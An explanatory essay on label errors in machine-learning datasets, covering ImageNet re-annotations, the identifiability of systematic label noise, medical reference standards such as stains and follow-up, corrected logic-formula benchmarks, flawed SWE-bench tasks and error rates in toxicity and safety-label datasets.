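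ImageNet's label errors have carried over into published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of them come from ImageNet, and of those that could be matched and checked, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. Its creators had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

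ImageNet-A also began with images that models got wrong, but people then kept only those that clearly showed a single object. A volunteer labelled 200 of its images and could decide on 140. The volunteer found 10% of those 140 labels wrong, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. The human selection may have removed the extra errors, although the models used for the first selection also had only 200 classes to choose from. In a simulation on ImageNet's own images, that restriction made the selection look stricter without making it much better at picking out wrong labels.

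### How independent were the new labels?

The new annotators avoided some causes of the original errors because they had more time, could compare several classes, and did not have to accept or reject a search engine's proposal. In most cases, however, they saw proposals from models instead, even though a re-annotation is supposed to test whether the models were right to reject a label.

The problem is most serious for ReaL. All six models had learned from ImageNet's training labels, and raters could choose only from the given label and the models' proposals. Raters never saw images where all six models agreed with the given label. If the models had learned from the training set to call a kayak a "canoe", no rater would have reviewed a kayak with that label.

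ReImageNet's annotators were less constrained. They saw up to five boxes from an object detector and the 20 classes that OpenCLIP rated most likely. OpenCLIP learns from captioned images on the web, so it does not share all of ImageNet's mistakes. The annotators could ignore the suggestions and choose any of the 1,000 classes, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced them.

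If both sets of labels were accurate, they would nearly always agree on whether ImageNet's label is right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compares them on the 48,912 images that ReImageNet's annotators could decide:

| | Right by ReImageNet | Wrong by ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right by ReaL | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| Wrong by ReaL | 4,448 | 3,008 |

ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is wrong for 86% of the images, but most of that agreement comes from the large number of correct labels. With these error rates, they would agree on 77% of images by chance. Only 40% of the labels that are wrong according to ReaL are also wrong according to ReImageNet. Overall, 6.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong according to both, and 20.2% are wrong according to at least one. The overall error rate is therefore much better established than which images are mislabeled.

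Many of the disagreements come from the 3,163 images that ReaL left without any label, since ReImageNet's annotators found a valid class in more of the validation set. Others probably come from revised class definitions and from small objects that a rater would miss in a quick look. The two sets of labels agree better about errors on images that many models got wrong, partly because wrong labels are so common there. In a sample of 486 such images, ReImageNet confirmed 68% of the labels that ReaL counted as wrong.

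One way to test the influence of model suggestions is to hide them. The volunteer who checked ImageNet-A saw only the image, its label and a dictionary definition. The same person checked 200 images that ImageNet-Hard had taken from sources other than ImageNet, could judge 143 of them, and rejected the labels of 41% of those. The volunteer also saw 30 control images on whose labels both re-annotations agreed, and could judge 29. The volunteer missed four of the 14 wrong labels among these and rejected none of the 15 correct ones. One person and 30 controls are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that people who see no model suggestions still find many errors in images that models get wrong, and may miss others.

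Kisel and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which annotators reconsider their answers after seeing a model's. They used an earlier stage of the ReImageNet work, which covered 625 classes and left out most wild animals. The annotators had rejected ImageNet's label for 2,972 images and chosen one or more other classes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, gave a valid answer that differed from theirs for about half of these. The annotators then looked at the images again, alongside four answers in random order: GPT-4o's, another model's, ImageNet's label and their own team's earlier choice. They were not told where each answer came from.

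The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the disputed cases. They did so for 52.6% of the images where they had earlier chosen a single class and 49.5% of those where they had chosen several. They kept at least part of their earlier answer, without adding GPT-4o's, in 30.9% and 47.5% of cases respectively. Although they were trained and had taken their time, they changed many of their earlier corrections. For half of the disputed images with a single earlier class, they discarded that class completely.

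These reversals cast more doubt on the replacement labels than on the finding that ImageNet's labels were wrong. An annotator can see that a photograph does not show a pier and still choose the wrong name for what it does show. Kisel and colleagues took the changes as evidence that GPT-4o can find mistakes in human labels. This is plausible, because the annotators did not know which answer was the model's. But the study had no control in which one of the four answers was convincing but wrong, so it is hard to tell how many of the changes were corrections and how many were due to suggestion.

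## Which label errors can a model not see?

Unlike the people who re-annotated ImageNet, a model trained only on a dataset cannot look anything up, so it cannot detect a mistake that annotators made on every image of some kind. The data would look the same if the wrong label were right. The model can still find a mistake that annotators avoided on most similar images.

### Two worlds with the same data

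Suppose a dataset contains 100 photographs of a horned snake on sand, all labelled "horned viper". In world A, the photographers were in the Sahara and the snakes are horned vipers. In world B, they were in an American desert, the snakes are sidewinders, and the annotators mistook every one for a horned viper. The species look so alike that the photographs could be identical in both worlds.

| | World A | World B |
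|---|---|---|
| Photographs | the same 100 | the same 100 |
| Given label | horned viper | horned viper |
| True label | horned viper | sidewinder |
| Label errors | 0 | 100 |

A program that uses only images and labels gets the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same flags. If it flags k of the 100 labels, it raises k false alarms in world A and misses 100 − k errors in world B. These two numbers always add up to 100, even with a larger network or a million more photographs labelled in the same way.

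Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always lead to different data. The true labels in this example are not identifiable, so a detector can choose between the worlds only by making an assumption. Confident learning, for instance, assumes that every sidewinder has the same chance of being mislabelled. This assumption excludes a world in which annotators get all the horned ones wrong and the rest right.

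### When the chance of an error depends on the image

Most shared mistakes are not made by every annotator, because some know the difference. How much those annotators' labels reveal depends on how the errors arise. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) contrasts two models of how labels go wrong. The simpler one, which confident learning assumes, gives each pair of classes a fixed chance of confusion. In the other, that chance also depends on everything in the image. The simpler model is still standard, according to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026).

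Consider a group of photographs that look the same to a model, each showing a dog or a cat. The share with the label "dog" is

share labelled "dog" = share of dogs × P("dog" label for a dog) + share of cats × P("dog" label for a cat).

The model can estimate the left side of the formula from the data, but many combinations on the right side give the same result. The first two rows of the table are based on an example with two unnamed classes in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022). The third row follows from the same formula.

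| Explanation | Share of dogs | Dogs labelled "dog" | Cats labelled "dog" | Share labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dogs, many errors | 100% | 70% | no cats | 70% |
| Mixed, fewer errors | 70% | 90% | 23.3% | 70% |
| All cats, mostly errors | 0% | no dogs | 70% | 70% |

If the third explanation is true, a model that pools the labels of similar examples will flag the 30% of labels that are "cat", which are the only correct ones.

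More labels per image can rule out some explanations. If three people label each photograph independently, all three choose "dog" for 34% of the photographs under the first explanation and for 51% under the second. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the labels carry information about every class, three independent labels are enough to recover the error rates, and two are not enough in general. But their theorem does not establish which class is which. Under the third explanation, all three people also choose "dog" for 34% of the photographs, and adding more annotators would never distinguish this explanation from the first. To choose between them, one has to assume that people are right more often than wrong, and a systematic error can make that assumption false.

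Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, assume less about the annotators but need more labels, at least 2C − 1 per image for C classes, which is three for two classes and 1,999 for a thousand. Collecting that many is unaffordable, so they generate the missing labels from those of each image's nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues describe a similar shortcut that treats an image and its two nearest neighbours as one image with three labels. The three images must have the same true label. They cite tests in which this held for over 99% of images when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and for about 80% when the network was trained on noisy labels. Errors in the three labels must also be independent, which is doubtful because people are likely to make the same mistake on images that look alike.

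### Assumptions and trusted labels

Other methods add assumptions about the errors. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar images have similar error rates. This is plausible, but it cannot rule out world B, where all 100 photographs have the same error rate of 100%. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists a limit on error rates among the common assumptions. A strict enough limit excludes world B, but only because it rules out such high error rates in advance.

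A third approach separates the features that define a class from those that mislead annotators. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves that the error rates are identifiable if a method can recover the misleading features. The paper also relies on earlier work that treats the labels of reliable-looking examples as correct. In world B, every wrong label would look reliable because all the similar photographs have the same label.

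Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out how much these errors must cost. For each image they compare how clearly the given labels favour the right class with how clearly the true labels do. If an image certainly belongs to class 2, and annotators would choose classes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, this relative signal is (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.3. A weaker signal requires more data, about four times as much when the signal is half as strong. If the most likely given label is a wrong one, the signal is zero and more data cannot help. When such images make up a share ε of the data and there are K classes, the worst case for any learner that uses only the given labels is

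extra error ≥ (1 − 1/K) × ε.

This is the error rate of random guessing on those images. Im and Grigas (2023) similarly concluded in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, with two classes, learning from noisy examples is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

The share ε can be small even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled 40% of the images. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the human labels, and by comparing their predictions estimated that ε was no more than 4%, so the right label was still the most common one for nearly all kinds of image. But CIFAR-10 is an easy case, and ε must be much higher for the ImageNet wildlife classes in which over 90% of the labels are wrong.

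Trusted labels can reveal such errors directly. In the snake example, if the annotators treated all 100 photographs alike, one reliable label from a herpetologist would show which possibility is true. *InstanT* (2023) argues that slightly more than three trusted examples per class are enough to identify error rates that vary from image to image when a model produced the doubtful labels.

Choosing which images to check is the hard part. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 in each class. A random sample would need about 2,900 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a particular class. Checking one image from every class takes only 1,000 images and would catch any class whose labels are all wrong, but it would probably miss a mistake that affects only one kind of image within a class.

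### The reversal in the model rankings

If models learn systematic errors from their training labels, they should repeat those errors on new images. Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on the 1,428 flagged validation images for which most crowd workers had preferred the flagging model's suggestion to the original label. The table shows how often six of the networks matched the original label and the corrected one.

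| Network | Original label | Rank | Corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.6% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.8% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

On the images whose labels were corrected, NASNet, a large and accurate network, fell from first place to 29th when scored against the new labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Rankings on the whole validation set hardly changed, because these images are only 2.9% of those with a usable label. The 16-point gap between the two networks on these images amounts to only about half a point on the whole set.

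Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks have enough capacity to learn the annotators' systematic errors and other habits, while smaller ones learn only the broader patterns. They also suggest that researchers chose newer network designs by their scores on the original validation labels, which favors designs that repeat the errors in those labels. They did not distinguish these causes from each other, or from a third possibility, that larger networks are more sensitive to any difference between the training and test labels.

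Size only partly explains the ranking. Four larger versions of ResNet-18, with 34 to 152 layers, all scored between 70% and 74% on the corrected labels, so most of the drop in score came between 18 and 34 layers. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, ranked near the bottom on both sets of labels. The software library that supplied the trained network also mattered. The top 12 networks on the corrected labels all came from PyTorch, and six of the seven designs available in both PyTorch and Keras did better in their PyTorch version. NASNet came from Keras, and the Keras ResNet-50 scored about the same.

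### Could the flags have caused the reversal?

How the images were selected may also have contributed. The test included only images for which a ResNet-50 had ranked another class above the given label, and the corrected label was always that network's top prediction. A network that made the same predictions would therefore score 100% on the corrected labels and 0% on the original ones, regardless of its accuracy on other images. None of the 34 networks did, so even the ResNet-50s in the ranking must have differed somewhat from the one used to select the images, perhaps in how they cropped them.

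This can distort a ranking. Suppose 100 labels are wrong and two equally good networks each give the true label for 60 of the images, independently of each other. If the test uses only images that the first network flagged, it contains the 60 that network got right, so the first network scores 100% and the second only 60%. Choosing the images with the second network's flags reverses the result. Similarly, an image could never count in NASNet's favour if NASNet found the error but the flagging network did not.

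This would favour networks that resemble the flagging one, and PyTorch's ResNet-50 came second. That alone does not explain why ResNet-18 came first, almost nine points ahead. Some of the corrections may also be wrong. Experts who reviewed some of the flagged images preferred the model's suggestion less often than the crowd did, so they can have agreed with at most about 80% of the crowd's corrections. However, Northcutt and colleagues found the same negative relationship between the two scores on the 468 images where all five workers agreed on the new label, which is evidence that crowd mistakes are not the main cause.

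The relationship disappeared when a label counted as correct if it was among a network's five best guesses. NASNet had the corrected label in its top five for 97% of the images, so it usually ranked the right class near the top but below another one. Repeating the test with 13 networks on CIFAR-10 gave a similar reversal, but with only 18 images. VGG-11 matched 12 of the corrected labels, and the larger VGG-19 matched seven. A VGG network had also produced the flags for CIFAR-10.

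### A test that does not depend on flags

ReImageNet allows a better test because its annotators relabelled every validation image, flagged or not. They rejected the original label for 4,150 images that show a different ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues measured how often ten models matched the new labels. The table gives the percentages for four of the models.

| Model | One class, original label kept | One class, original label rejected | Several classes, original label rejected | Overall gain from new labels |
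|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9 | 46.1 | 40.2 | 5.10 |
| SigLIP | 92.9 | 43.7 | 37.1 | 2.99 |
| EffNet-L2 | 96.0 | 36.3 | 31.9 | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | 96.9 | 35.6 | 29.8 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4 is a general language model that can process images, and SigLIP was trained to match images with text. EffNet-L2 and EVA-02 are supervised models, trained to reproduce ImageNet's labels. Where annotators had rejected the original label, each of the ten models matched the new label on only 29% to 46% of images. EVA-02, the strongest supervised model on the original labels, had an overall accuracy 0.05 percentage points higher on the corrected labels.

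That tiny gain is informative. EVA-02 matched the new labels on about 1,396 of the 4,150 images, and each of these matches raised its score. Yet its total rose by only about 24 images out of 48,114. It must have lost credit elsewhere, and the only way to lose credit was to have given an original label that the annotators later rejected:

rejected labels matched ≥ 1,396 − 24 = 1,372.

EVA-02 therefore repeated at least a third of the rejected labels, and by the same calculation EffNet-L2 repeated at least 27%. With 1,000 classes to choose from, a model would almost never do this by chance.

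Another explanation is that these images are simply harder. Volkov and colleagues describe them as difficult, and GPT-5.4, which was not built around ImageNet's labels, matched fewer than half of the new labels. Difficulty could even explain some of the repeated labels, because a model can confuse a sidewinder with a horned viper for the same reason a person does. Some of the new labels are probably wrong too, since the annotators dropped many of their own corrections when they reconsidered them.

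But difficulty alone would probably lower every model's score without changing the ranking much. EVA-02 was 16 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on single-class images where the annotators kept the original label, and more than 10 points behind where they rejected it. Most likely, these images are hard for every model, and supervised models lose their lead because part of it came from learning ImageNet's labeling patterns. The annotators were shown suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same kind as SigLIP, which may have widened the gap between SigLIP and the supervised models.

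### What a model trained on other data can add

An outside model can tell world A from world B if it learned the snakes' names from people who knew them. For example, a model trained on captioned web images may have seen thousands of sidewinders that herpetologists had named correctly. Such a model could recognise the kayaks in ImageNet's "canoe" class in the same way, once it had the right word for them.

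An outside model that supplies better image features, but not class names, can help a classifier tolerate many wrong labels but can't correct a mistake that annotators always make. Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on other images, and fitted a simple classifier to them using the noisy human labels of CIFAR-10. Even with 40% of these labels wrong, the classifier labelled 95.7% of the test images correctly. On the noisy labels of CIFAR-100 it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. Good features make it easier to pool the labels of similar images, but the class names still come from the same annotators, so if they call every sidewinder a horned viper, the classifier will learn to do the same.

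Outside models also share mistakes. Volkov and colleagues paired GPT-5.4 with another version of SigLIP because earlier work had found their errors to be uncorrelated. But when the two gave the same answer for an ImageNet image, that answer differed from the new label 4.7% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would rarely choose the same wrong class out of 1,000. Some of these cases are probably errors in the new labels, and others are mistakes both models make.

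The web is one likely cause of shared mistakes. The search engines behind ImageNet's labels find pictures largely through the text around them, and models trained on captions learn from similar text. If most websites call a pet simply a "ferret", or give the wrong name for a snake, the error can reach both the dataset and the model checking it. Adding more models may not help much. Liu and colleagues warn that labels produced by several models tend to become dependent on one another because the models are trained in similar ways.

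## Which checks go beyond another person's opinion?

Two people or two models can make the same mistake, so better evidence about a label comes from something the original annotators did not use, such as a chemical stain or a diagnosis made a year later. The table orders six kinds of check by how independent they are of the original labelling.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it still shares |
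|---|---|---|
| The same task, repeated by other people | Slips of attention | Misconceptions, bad instructions, anything the image does not show |
| Experts with more time | Overlooked details, popular misconceptions | Beliefs common to the experts, anything the image does not show |
| The origin of the item | Lookalikes and mix-ups | Mistakes in the records |
| A physical measurement | Features that the original image hides | Mistakes in taking the sample or reading the result |
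| A later outcome | Mistakes that everyone made at the time | Errors in cases that nobody followed up |
| A formal proof or executed test | Any breach of the stated conditions | Mistakes in stating the conditions |

The rows are ordered by how independent each check is of human opinion, not by accuracy, and a careful specialist can be right more often than a badly written test. Even the checks in the lower rows involve some opinion, because people have to read stains and decide what a test should require.

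### From more people to specialists

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much discussion adds to voting when doctors grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed, a procedure called adjudication.

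Each specialist working alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final grades classed as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the rest were found only in the discussion. False alarms were rare, so most of the errors were missed cases. If two of the three overlook something, they outvote the one who noticed it, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out.

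Adjudication also caught some systematic errors. Dust or a flaw on a camera lens leaves the same spot on many photographs that can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease. When three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, their majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade in 193 cases. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these differences and image artefacts such as dust spots for 20%.

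If all three specialists made the same error, it would have stayed in the final grades, because they discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. Discussion also could not have revealed macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in eyes without the fatty deposits that often accompany it. Diagnosing the swelling generally takes stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan of the retina. The specialists all worked from the same photographs and had neither, so they relied on the deposits.

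The expert re-annotations of ImageNet still rely on other people's opinions, and so do many studies that use tissue samples. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, the consensus of 11 pathologists missed two small prostate cancers out of 109, and an AI tool found them. But two specialists made the reference diagnoses, so if the tool had flagged a tumour that both had overlooked, the study would have counted it as a false alarm.

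### Tracing an item to its origin

Tracing where an item came from can settle its label when its appearance is not enough. Volkov and colleagues traced the "Saharan horned viper" photograph to Utah and relabelled the snake a sidewinder. That photograph is from ImageNet's validation set, so the finding is not evidence that any of the 416 "horned viper" training images that Northcutt and colleagues had counted as sidewinders were mislabelled. A model that had trouble telling the two species apart could produce a large count even if most of the labels were right. To check the count, somebody would have to trace a sample of the 416 images, which is possible only for pictures published with a name or a place.

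Medical datasets have better records. Camelyon16 contains 400 very large microscope images, called slides, of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The organisers of a competition labelled each slide as normal or as containing tumour. Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumour in small patches of these slides (*Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, 2017). The network marked tumour in two slides labelled normal, numbers 086 and 144. The organisers confirmed that data processing errors had caused both wrong labels and that the patients were unaffected.

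The patients' doctors had therefore probably made the right diagnosis, and somebody made the mistake while assembling the dataset. The network had found a clerical error, which is less impressive than finding a cancer that pathologists had missed, but easier to confirm.

Liu and colleagues write that both slides were in their training set. According to their appendix, they excluded slide 144 after preliminary experiments revealed its tumour, so only slide 086 contributed to the published results. The network recognised the tumour in slide 086 even though it had been trained with that tumour labelled as normal tissue. This is probably because training pools similar examples, and patches from 88 correctly labelled tumour slides outweighed the mislabelled ones. Training drew its normal patches in equal shares from about 200 slides, so slide 086 supplied well under 1% of them, and only some of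 its patches can have contained tumour.

Liu and colleagues also found seven tumour slides on which the annotators had not outlined all of the tumour. A pathologist confirmed these, so this check also relied on expert opinion.

### Stains and biopsies

*1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers labelled Camelyon16 and its successor, Camelyon17. The organisers started with the hospitals' pathology reports, and experienced observers then re-examined every slide. The slides carry a standard stain that colours all tissue in shades of purple and pink, so a few tumour cells are easy to overlook. When they were unsure, the observers checked the next slice of the same lymph node, which was stained for cytokeratin. Breast cancer cells contain this protein and normal lymph node cells mostly do not, so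 the stain can reveal a tumour that is hard to see on the original slide.

The cytokeratin stain responds to the chemistry of the cells, so its errors have little to do with how closely an observer looked at the first slide. But both slides depend on the same choice of tissue. A group of tumour cells less than 0.2 mm across may lie in one slice and not in the next. Pathologists examine a lymph node at only a few levels, and neither stain can reveal a tumour that lies between them. Litjens and colleagues note that even with the cytokeratin stain, pathologists sometimes miss a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body.

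The organisers also used models to look for mistakes, by checking the slides where the competition's best algorithms disagreed with the labels. They corrected 3 of 1,399 labels. This suggests that the stain had left few errors, although the search could not find mistakes that the algorithms had learned from the labels. The outlines of the tumours were less reliable than the labels of whole slides. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis* (2024) lists missing outlines, blurred boundaries, poor staining and tissue changed by treatment among the remaining problems.

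A stain settled one disagreement between a model and a doctor. In 2025, three health boards in Wales ran a commercial AI program on 848 sets of stomach biopsies after pathologists had reported on them without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose report diagnosed a benign ulcer. The program rated cancer as highly probable, so the hospital's clinical lead reviewed the case. A cytokeratin stain then showed cells spreading through tissue where they did not belong, and the diagnosis became adenocarcinoma, a form of stomach cancer. Because the normal stomach lining also contains cytokeratin, a pathologist still had to judge whether the stained cells were in the wrong place.

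The evidence for the program's other successes is weaker. The program found seven cases of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer, which the original reports had left out. People confirmed all seven by looking again, but they already knew what the program had flagged. The program also raised false alarms in 39 cases.

Aslam and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the program, report that it found all 40 cancers. The reference diagnosis included a second review only when the program and the pathologist disagreed, so a cancer that both missed would count as a correct result.

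In other disputes, the evidence supported the human label. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* describes three slides with high-grade cancer that a model had called benign. Two pathologists, who knew neither the model's answer nor each other's, agreed with the original diagnoses. Crushed and folded tissue partly hid the cancer on all three slides. The doctors who first diagnosed it had also ordered extra stains, including one for a protein typical of prostate cells, so the original labels were based on more than the tissue's appearance.

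### Waiting for the outcome

A patient's later history can expose a mistake that every reader of an image made. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening test but before the next test is due. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 interval cancers in patients who had earlier breast surgery or markers left from a biopsy. The diagnoses came 98 to 328 days after mammograms that had seemed clear.

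The AI tool marked the site of the cancer in only three of the 18 mammograms. It marked a different part of the breast in seven and gave a low risk score to the other eight. Comparing the tool's readings with the radiologists' would have revealed no disagreement on those eight, and only the outcome showed that something was wrong.

A later cancer diagnosis does not show exactly what was wrong with an earlier negative label, because the tumour may have grown after the mammogram or been invisible on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists re-examined the mammograms of women in a Swiss screening programme who later had interval cancers. They judged that the first readers had potentially missed 31.1% of the cancers, and they saw nothing abnormal in the other 68.9%. Some of the negative labels in that second group were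 probably wrong if "negative" means that the woman had no cancer, but they were correct if it means that the mammogram showed no sign of cancer.

The 31.1% is partly a matter of opinion too. Radiologists who know where a tumour later appeared are more likely to see a trace of it when they look again, so estimates of this kind vary with whether they know about the cancer.

Follow-up results also depend on which patients get further tests. Nine of the 18 interval cancers were found on MRI scans that doctors had ordered because the patients were at high risk. Without those scans, the negative readings of the nine mammograms would have seemed correct for longer.

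### Formal proofs

In logic, a computer can check some labels exactly. The datasets FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a notation for statements about "all" and "some". To test a language model on them, people ask it to write a formula for a sentence, and a program checks whether that formula is logically equivalent to the one in the dataset. GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, and the dataset's creators said that humans had checked 1,000 of them.

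Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items by hand in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. They found wrong formulas in 117 of the FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of the MALLS items (42%). The FOLIO figure is high partly because 73 of the items are stories of about six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences has a wrong formula. If each faulty item has only one such sentence, about 18% of the FOLIO sentences have wrong formulas.

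For one MALLS item, the sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The two formulas, in simplified form, are

original: relaxing → scenery and activities,

corrected: scenery and activities → relaxing.

The original formula implies that a week in a dull hotel cannot be relaxing, but the English sentence does not. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, can prove that the two formulas are not equivalent, but it cannot prove which one matches the English sentence, because the sentence is not a formula.

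Most of the corrections rest on human judgement. Two reviewers with training in logic each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and discussed those items until they agreed. Software could have caught some errors without the reviewers, since 29 of the 117 faulty FOLIO items broke the rules of the notation, for example with a missing bracket.

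The solver played a larger part in checking FOLIO's other labels, which record whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the story. A conclusion follows if the story and the denial of the conclusion cannot both be true. With the original formulas, the solver's answer differed from the given label 18% of the time, mostly because the formulas were wrong. The reviewers corrected the formulas and 17 of the 202 labels, then reran the solver to confirm that the new labels fitted the new formulas. In a few cases they had to add unstated background knowledge that the story depended on.

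The corrections made a large difference to the models' scores. The table gives the percentage of formulas that matched the reference.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

After reviewers corrected the reference formulas, every score rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. When an original reference was wrong, a program could prove that a model's correct formula differed from it, and the model lost the point. Some of the gain may have come from another change, because Brunello and colleagues also corrected the list of symbols they gave the models. The reviewers corrected the references without seeing the models' formulas, so they can't have adjusted the references to fit.

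Gemma 4 was also useful as a detector. It rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. In a simulation, a reviewer who never errs had to check about 20% of the items to bring FOLIO to 90% correct when the order was based on Gemma's verdicts, compared with 76% when the order was random.

### Executed tests

Software tests seem to leave even less room for opinion, because a computer runs the program and reports whether it passed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model reads a problem description, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed code passes tests the model has not seen. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

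OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Faults should be common in tasks selected this way, as in the ImageNet photographs that every classifier misses. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the whole set would be faulty.

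In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of solving the problem. One task, from the project pylint, was to add a feature that reads type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests required something that wasn't in the description. The description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one fault, but the tests cover three, because the programmer who wrote them had fixed all three at once.

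A model can also pass a test because it saw the answer during training, in which case the pass is weak evidence that it can program. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes that introduced the setting.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, and a review by AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%. People made the final judgment about the tests in both audits, so the most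 mechanical check in the table needed expert opinion to correct it.

### Agreement before the check

The cytokeratin stain could settle the dispute over the Welsh biopsy because pathologists had long since agreed on what stained cells in such a place mean. The Camelyon organisers also used fixed definitions, under which a metastasis counts as large if it measures more than 2 mm. Anyone who doubted a label knew what observation would prove it wrong, and could not easily change the standard after seeing the result.

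Examining an image more closely does not resolve a disagreement between specialists who are using different definitions. Some of the retina specialists had counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina as a sign of macular oedema, although the protocol set the limit at one. The boundary between moderate and severe disease was also vague. Krause and colleagues found that many disagreements disappeared once the specialists had agreed on more precise definitions.

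The logic datasets had the same problem. "Some pets are not mammals" can mean that there is at least one such pet or at least two, and the reviewers found similar ambiguities in 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items. They adopted a convention for each common type of ambiguity and marked the sentences as ambiguous. A solver can apply such a convention without error, but it cannot show that the convention was right. The faulty pylint task did not even have a convention, since nobody had told the model that the function's name mattered.

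Agreement on a test is not enough, because people could agree on one that has nothing to do with the disease. Pathologists rely on cytokeratin because these cancer cells contain it, so the test result depends on the cells and not on what people believe about them. Philosophers dispute whether a label such as "cruel" also refers to something independent of people's beliefs that a test could detect.

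## What happens when the methods are run on labels of harm and offence?

Label-error detection needs only examples, labels and a way to find similar examples, so it also works on labels that mark a comment as toxic or a chatbot's reply as harmful. Developers use such labels to train chatbots to avoid harm. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched eleven datasets of this kind and reported errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels. People checked only a small share of those reported errors.

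Seven of the datasets come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments, and each covers a different label, such as toxicity, insult or threat. The other four consist of conversations with chatbots. The method flagged texts whose labels differed from those of their nearest neighbours.

| Dataset | What people originally judged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | Whether a comment is toxic | 4.8% |
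| Civil Comments, six other labels | Whether it is an insult, a threat and so on | 2.2–5.7% |
| BeaverTails | Whether a reply to a question is safe | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | Whether each of two replies is safe | 4.5% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Which of two conversations is less harmful | 15.1% |
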